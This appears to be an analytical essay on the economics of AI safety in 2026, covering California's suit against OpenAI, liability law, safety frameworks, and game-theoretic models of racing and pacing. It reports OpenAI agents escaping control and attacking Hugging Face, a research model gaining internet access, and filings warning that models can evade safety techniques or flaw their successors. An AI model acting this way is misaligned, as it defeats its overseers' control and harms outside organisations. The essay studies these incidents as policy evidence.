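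California sued OpenAI on November 16. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then obstructed the state's investigation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI answers that it has published detailed reports and notified the affected organisations, and that California is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. It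 has some grounds for the last point, since Anthropic searched its own records after the attack and found three cases of its models doing something similar.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $200,000, which OpenAI earns in a few minutes. The penalties could be far larger if the court counted every person it found OpenAI had misled about its safeguards. The state's other requests could matter more, because they would require OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

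Insurers seem wary of covering AI developers, though little is public about what they charge. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, but one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic paid the authors. Around the same time, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Clyde & Co notes that insurers must also decide whether an intrusion by an AI model counts as an ordinary cyberattack. Until they do, a victim like Hugging Face can't be sure that its own policy would pay either.

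### Which legal duties apply now?

The European Union has the heaviest penalties. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. At OpenAI's recent rate of sales, the maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far it applies to a research model that stays inside the company.

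A separate EU law on defective products will cover software, including AI, that companies put on sale from December 9, 2026. Victims, who needn't be customers, won't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that a defect caused the harm. In complicated cases, courts can presume even that. But the law compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national laws, which vary.

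California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting at frontier developers (compared in *Regulating the Frontier*, American Enterprise Institute, 2026). California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't make them compensate victims. Legislators gave up liability provisions to get it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

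California's SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. The governor had vetoed Wiener's broader bill in 2024.

A month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Self-interest could explain the change. OpenAI was already paying for tighter controls, and a stricter law would make its competitors pay for them too. OpenAI also foresaw lawsuits, and may have preferred a rule it could help write.

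## Does a reputation for safety earn money?

A company may do more for safety than the law requires because it wants to be known for it. If competitors copy its practices to win back the staff and customers who prefer a careful developer, the industry gets safer without a new law. A less flattering theory is that AI companies talk about danger because it helps them sell their products.

### The race to the top

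Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it a "race to the top" when companies copy a competitor's responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) contrasts this with a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safety because each fears losing ground to the others. He doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He sees Anthropic's role as showing that a responsible practice is workable and letting "market-like forces" push other companies to adopt it.

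Amodei's main example is recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a particular practice at the company. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

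Suppose a safety practice costs a company $5 million a year and attracts researchers worth $8 million, all of whom would otherwise have worked for its only rival. The company gains $3 million and the rival loses $8 million. If the rival copies the practice, the researchers divide as they did before, and each company is $5 million worse off than if neither had started. Neither will stop, because stopping would save $5 million but lose researchers worth $8 million. Firms in Tsoy's supply-chain model overspend on safety for much the same reason, except that they compete for customers instead of researchers.

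A practice that attracted researchers worth only $4 million to a company would not spread this way, however much it protected outsiders. A company would also have a reason to drop the practice if recruits wouldn't notice.

Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic has sometimes chosen to go slower. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that it delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. By late 2026, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI and helping to set the pace. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record validates the strategy overall, but this is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the other companies would have moved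 without Anthropic.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the practice most often credited to the race to the top. In a framework, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version, so it is possible to date the frameworks' spread.

| First published | Developer | Circumstances |
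|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | No law or joint pledge |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | A month after the first international AI safety summit, in Britain |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Days before the second summit, in Seoul |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic | After companies at Seoul pledged to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Cohere, Nvidia | The Paris summit, which was the deadline in the pledge |

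Anthropic (2026) says its framework encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". The dates are consistent with this, although Google DeepMind took eight months. Neither company was legally required to publish one, and both compete with Anthropic for researchers. But the British government had been asking developers for their safety policies before its summit, so both companies may also have been responding to that request.

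Competition is a poor explanation for why seven companies published safety frameworks within 15 days of one another in February 2025. The timing looks much more like companies meeting a deadline than like seven employers losing recruits at once. But eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed the pledge had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the French developer Mistral among the companies that hadn't in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

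The law came last, when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A passage of the act quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) describes frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" but voluntary reporting as too uneven to protect the public. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul pledge had also drawn on the three earliest frameworks. Anthropic's example therefore probably spread, but largely because governments took it up. That is a real achievement for the strategy but weak evidence that safety pays, since companies will publish what a law requires whether or not recruits care.

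Model cards, also called system cards, are reports on individual models. Academic and industry researchers proposed them in 2019, before Anthropic existed. By late 2025 all five leading American developers were publishing some form of them, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found major differences in depth. Anthropic's covered reward hacking and the model's internal workings, while xAI's concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack.

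### Does anyone notice a step down?

Recruits can reward a framework only if they know what is in it. Zhu traced individual commitments through 12 framework revisions by seven developers. Of about 300 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The developers also added 173 new commitments, so weakened, removed or moved commitments made up roughly half of all the changes.

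Most of the developers published an account of their changes, such as a changelog or a blog post, but they failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings there, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI research, and it removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and the results need some caution because AI models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently. Still, a job candidate comparing two employers would have to read old and new versions side by side to find many of these changes, so a company gets more credit for announcing a commitment than it loses by weakening one.

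Companies can also copy each other's weaker safety policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. It also promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomed the matching promise as support for a race to the top, but feared that other companies would use the rest of the changes as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

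Zhu's counts allow a rough check on that fear. Four other developers revised their frameworks between April and July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more of their existing commitments than they weakened, while Naver and xAI did the opposite. So there was no general retreat, at least by number of changes. (One important weakening could outweigh ten small improvements.)

### Do buyers and recruits choose the safer company?

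In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among people who ranked both, 59 percent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66 percent trusted it more than Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7 percent of users, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT. Its share was much higher in coding, at a third of the market, which suggests that many of its users chose it for the quality of its work.

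In Zou's survey, 41 percent of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. For ChatGPT and Gemini, the figures among non-users were 54 and 60 percent. Non-users thus trusted Claude less than the assistants of Anthropic's two larger rivals, even though Anthropic's public image centres on safety. The survey can't show whether using Claude builds trust or people who already trust it are more likely to sign up.

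Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions. Price was the main reason for 38 percent of the choices. On average, people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations and $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers. Both features protect the subscriber. The plans didn't differ in the developer's safety record, so the experiment didn't measure what people would pay to protect somebody else.

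Other experiments give a similarly mixed picture:

- In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants would pay for a label that identified AI systems that were certain not to leak their data. Those who used the AI offered even more than the label could earn them in the experiment. This supports the idea that a credible certificate of alignment could sell, though the label in the experiment was infallible.
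- *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI with the answers they actually rewarded. People who said they valued safety didn't reliably favour answers containing refusals or words of caution. The estimated effects were positive but too uncertain to rule out chance. Refusing isn't the same as being safe, of course, and some of these people may have wanted a model that was both safe and willing to help.
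- In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were likelier to say they would pay something for an AI agent, but those willing to pay did not offer significantly more.

The last of these results concerns trust in AI in general. If general trust is what brings people into the market, a developer's safety record can also win or lose customers for its competitors. The value of a good reputation is then partly an externality, so each company has too little reason to protect it.

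For recruiting, the most direct evidence is Amodei's own account, which has an obvious bias. He asked candidates who had just accepted a job from him which practice had attracted them, and someone who came mainly for the pay would have been unlikely to say so. But his strategy works as long as rivals believe the message and respond, and he reports that they do.

The evidence is firmer that some employees will give up money over safety. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), lists several examples, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He founded a nonprofit rather than joining a more careful competitor. Coxon quit Anthropic, which has perhaps the strongest reputation for safety in the industry, in September 2026,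 probably also giving up millions. People who care this much do put pressure on their employers, but when they leave the industry altogether, no rival gains from having been safer.

### Are the warnings a sales strategy?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that their most advanced systems could endanger humanity and needed regulation. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. Alexander lists three common answers and rejects them all.

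One reason AI companies might warn that their products are dangerous is to generate hype, since a product that might be able to wipe out humanity sounds capable enough for office work. This could work on investors, who want to hear that the technology is powerful. It should work less well on business customers, who pay for agents that stay within their permissions and may not want to hear that the manufacturer fears losing control. Not every AI company gives such warnings. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, runs a company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

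Another answer is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that such talk was once again pushing aside dangers that exist today, such as military uses of AI. Research on public opinion mostly contradicts this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also found the distraction argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems had held steady or grown. Neither paper settles whether regulators and funders, who have limited time and money, have shifted their attention. If OpenAI hoped to distract the authorities, it failed,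 because states were suing it over ChatGPT's present harms that same autumn.

According to Alexander, the most popular answer is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the officials who regulate them. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of American airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. People also use the term for a company that lobbies for rules its smaller rivals can't afford. If complying with a rule cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but 20 percent of revenue for a startup with $100 million in sales.

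Legislators can avoid this by exempting small companies. The heavier duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would likewise burden the leaders and leave challengers free to catch up. Whether a proposal shuts out competitors depends on whom it covers, so we can learn little from a company's enthusiasm for "regulation" in general.

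Some critics think the companies want rules that are too weak. In October 2026 Anthropic was offering members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant (2026) called the bill a bad joke in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. A weak law can serve a company as well as a burdensome one can, especially if it prevents a stricter one. But anyone who accuses Anthropic of seeking both should specify which provisions are too weak and which are burdensome, because otherwise any proposal would count as proof.

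### Alexander's reply

Alexander first argues that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computer science's highest award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, left Google in 2023 to warn people. This is good evidence that companies didn't invent the concern, but it doesn't explain why they publicised it so heavily in the months before their share sales.

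He also points out that company leaders said the same things long before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology at all, he took part in a long discussion about superintelligence destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he was already worrying in public about an arms race between developers. The 2013 discussion took place eight years before his company was founded, so Amodei, at least, is very unlikely to have invented these concerns to promote it, though a person can hold a belief for years and still choose a profitable moment to repeat it.

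Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". He seems right about hype and distraction, because a developer that calls its own models dangerous makes it easier to prove in court later that the developer should have foreseen an accident. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company knew its models were dangerous. The argument is weaker against regulatory capture. Large companies in many industries have profited from regulation, and asking for it in September 2026 carried little immediate risk, because President Trump had shown little interest in regulating AI and was calling the danger a hoax.

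### When a sincere warning is also profitable

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that this concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent inside a company that might later hire them at several times their salary. He wants the government to set and enforce the rules.

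The share sale doesn't prove much by itself. Someone who believes others will build dangerous AI anyway could sincerely want more money to stay ahead of them. But that belief would justify almost any commercial decision, so outsiders can't easily tell when it has become an excuse. Outsiders also can't easily judge a company's motives when it asks for rules it already follows, since a conscientious company and a cynical one would both do that. A company would give better evidence of its sincerity by proposing a rule that would hurt its own business more than its competitors'.

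A developer's warning can be true even if it is insincere or profitable. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI is very dangerous, and that a developer would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if it were. If developers gained nothing from false alarms and issued warnings only 10 percent of the time when AI was not very dangerous, a warning should raise your estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 percent. If false alarms were good for business and developers raised them 60 percent of the time, a warning should raise it only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 percent. The profit motive makes the warning much weaker evidence, but the warning still raises the estimate. The profit motive doesn't weaken other evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face, because that evidence doesn't depend on the developer's word.

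Even a true and profitable warning may do little for alignment. If investors buy shares because the warning convinced them that the technology is powerful, the company has a reason to repeat it, but they will pay just as much if the company spends nothing on reducing the danger. A company has more reason to keep a safeguard working when researchers can inspect it and join because of it.

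## Would a developer slow down for safety?

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. A company that does this bears most of the losses itself, in sales and competitive position, while everyone shares the benefit. Recruits and customers may reward a company for a visible safeguard, but they are less likely to reward it for falling behind.

Slowing down can cost a developer a lot of revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. If a six-week pause in research had delayed this growth by six weeks, revenue for the quarter would have been about 16 percent, or $2.7 billion, lower. This estimate is rough. The loss could have been smaller, because many customers would have kept buying the older models, or larger over time, because some who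 left for a competitor might never have come back.

Unlike most safety measures, a delay also depends on competitors for its benefit. A company that fixes reward hacking has a safer model even if nobody copies the fix. But if a rival is two weeks behind and keeps going, a year's pause by the leader postpones a dangerous capability by only two weeks.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

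A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has an enmity of about 1, because its shareholders lose everything either way.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

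*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if μ/(*en*) is more than 1. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, so teams are more careful. With μ at 2 and full enmity, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here, except when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and halving it cuts the figure in the first row from 60 percent to 20 percent.

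More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. When everyone can see the ranking, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it.

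*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of doom. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

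Racing to build AGI can be rational for a firm even when the winner should expect a loss. Suppose reaching AGI has a 40 percent chance of earning the winner 10 and a 60 percent chance of every firm losing 10. The winner can expect to lose 2. But if a rival would otherwise reach AGI at the same odds, a firm that stays out can expect to lose 6. Each firm therefore joins the race, even though all of them would prefer to cancel it.

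Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, to get the advantages of being first, or too late, because each waits to learn from the others' mistakes. The second effect might restrain a company considering a risky product launch, but it is less likely to restrain the company's internal research, which rivals can't watch.

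### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Whether companies would slow down depends heavily on what they fear, as the table shows. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both slowed. Neither has a reason to keep a promise to slow down unless someone can enforce it.

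Suppose each company fears causing a disaster that would ruin it too, and this fear cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. A company that expects its rival to slow now does better by slowing as well, but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. There are two stable outcomes, both companies slowing and both racing, and which one happens depends on trust. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing gives A 3*p* and racing gives it 1 + *p*, so A should slow only if *p* is above one half.

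Companies in a prisoner's dilemma can still show restraint if they face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did. A company that breaks a truce gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, because its rival goes back to racing. The company does better by keeping the truce if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. But this reasoning fails if a single round of racing could give one company a permanent lead.

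Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a much richer version with two firms that care only about profit. Each firm continually chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, but not before, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's.

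The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a number called the effective hazard. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the results are:

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 | Racing |
| From 0.5 to (1 − *g*)α = 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

The middle range is a stag hunt, since both firms would earn more if both paced themselves, but neither can bring that about alone. In the top range, even a firm whose rival always races can gain by slowing for a while. The leader determines how far AI is ahead of safety research, so it can hold off the danger until its rival catches up. In the lowest range, both firms earn more by racing, so they wouldn't slow down even if they could sign a binding contract. Society might still want them to, because the firms consider only their own lost profits, not the loss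 of life.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep their newest models secret for a fixed period before release. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is then stable only if that period is short enough. If it is too long, a firm could build a big lead before its rival noticed, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Secrecy makes the race more dangerous in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it made the race safer. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they use information about rivals just to judge how much caution they can drop, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can notice when a rival speeds up and respond.

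People don't always behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development. Players took more risks when they fell behind. They weren't executives, but the result suggests that a company might be least willing to slow down just after a rival overtakes it.

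### What developers did in 2026

In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The company wanted developers to have an "option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development together, and said they would need a way to verify that their rivals had stopped. OpenAI had published a different view the day before. It said that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single company should decide the pace, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

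Anthropic said it would pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably paused too. The State of Brand, a business publication, called this the "cheapest kind of safety pledge", because it depends on verification systems that don't exist and that Anthropic concedes could take well over a decade to build. The criticism is fair in that the pledge required little of Anthropic in June. But a conditional pledge is still useful in a stag hunt, because each company needs to know that the others would join in.

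That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. He also said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

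OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its work twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

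These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop on its own, but they came after OpenAI had lost control of its own models. Carrying on could have led to another attack and more lawsuits, so the company had selfish reasons to stop. The pauses were also short, and a company can go on selling its existing models while it isn't training new ones. (OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which came during the second pause, cost it a product as well.)

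Between the two pauses, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents.
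2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon said they supported pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

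### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down alone. In his reading, the company would admit the evaluators but would take the other measures only if they applied across the industry. He also concluded that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", was the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it.

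Anthropic warned in the same filing that this could be dangerous. It said that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce flaws into their successors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The models had also become better at getting around some safety techniques, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment might decline. They might also develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

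Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks the dangers are. The business plan is more revealing, because in it Anthropic told potential investors that it had to pursue the same process its chief executive had proposed to slow down. The two positions are consistent if rivals would otherwise get there first, the same reasoning that traps both companies in the payoff table.

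### The November principles

On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". This time, Anthropic also set some limits on its own speed. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to research how to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that it also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

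Anthropic gives up fairly little by following the 14-day rule. During the wait, it can sell the new model, use it for safety research and keep using the previous model to improve capabilities. The rule is voluntary, but Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposes that there might be only six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely powerful AI, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

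The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice, at least if Anthropic was otherwise ready to train. The table separates what the two companies did on their own from what they made conditional on others or left to governments.

| | Done alone | Dependent on rivals or governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Promised to help develop ways to verify a slowdown | A pause, if others near the frontier verifiably pause |
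| OpenAI, August to October | Paused some training for two weeks, then its most capable models for 11 days | An international framework for slowing AI |
| Anthropic, September | Admitted outside evaluators | Industry-wide limits on pace, then global agreements |
| Anthropic, November | Adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training by at least six weeks | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and wider pacing |

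Both companies gave up days or weeks alone, and offered months or years only if everyone else did the same.

### Which game are the companies playing?

The companies' statements don't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", and the petition's signatories say that nobody can slow down alone. But in both games, a company that slows alone gets the worst payoff, and companies would support a binding agreement. To tell the games apart, we would need to know what a company does when it is confident that its rivals have slowed. OpenAI's pauses were too short to test this.

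Some evidence supports the stag hunt. Anthropic's filing lists a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI among the threats to its business. After the attack on Hugging Face, executives who had been racing began to say publicly that they wanted to slow down. If they meant it, their payoff from racing alone had fallen.

But one sceptic is enough to prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose company A fears disaster and would get 2 from racing alone, while company B thinks the danger is exaggerated and expects to get 4. B will race whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, despite its fear.

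The length of the delay probably matters too. A company that secretly carries on through a two-week pause gains little, and a shared fear of disaster could easily outweigh that gain, but one that carries on for two years might end up with a lead that nobody can close. The stag hunt therefore seems to describe short delays among the leading American developers reasonably well, while long ones look more like a prisoner's dilemma. Outside evaluators could change this by making progress harder to hide. They would be more useful if every developer let them in, since Anthropic can't learn from its own evaluators what OpenAI is doing.

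### The money on the other side

Developers have a large financial incentive to race. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Developers have to earn a return on this money and keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown would also hurt people who don't directly own shares in AI companies.

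Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. If the company spread these payments evenly over five years, it would owe about $3 billion a week whether or not it was training models. If it stopped training models, it could still use the computers to serve customers or do safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, told Mills that companies should stop devoting their computing power to improving models, which would force a slowdown.

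Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, nearly 50 times the $2.7 billion that a six-week delay might cost it in a quarter. The larger risk is to its market position, which a delay that applied to all its competitors would largely protect.

Listing on the stock market adds another pressure, because shareholders can see each quarter's results. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether anyone would still have the authority to pause a release after a missed revenue target. So far, investors have not punished Anthropic for slowing down. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after it announced the November limits. The rise doesn't show that investors would accept a year's delay, because they may have decided that this one was too short to matter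 or that new laws would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

### Would a pact to slow down be a cartel?

Companies could escape either game by agreeing to slow down, but US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. They can legally make similar decisions as long as each decides on its own. A developer can therefore safely announce its own delay. But companies in a stag hunt need to tell each other "we will slow down if you do", which comes closer to proposing an illegal agreement.

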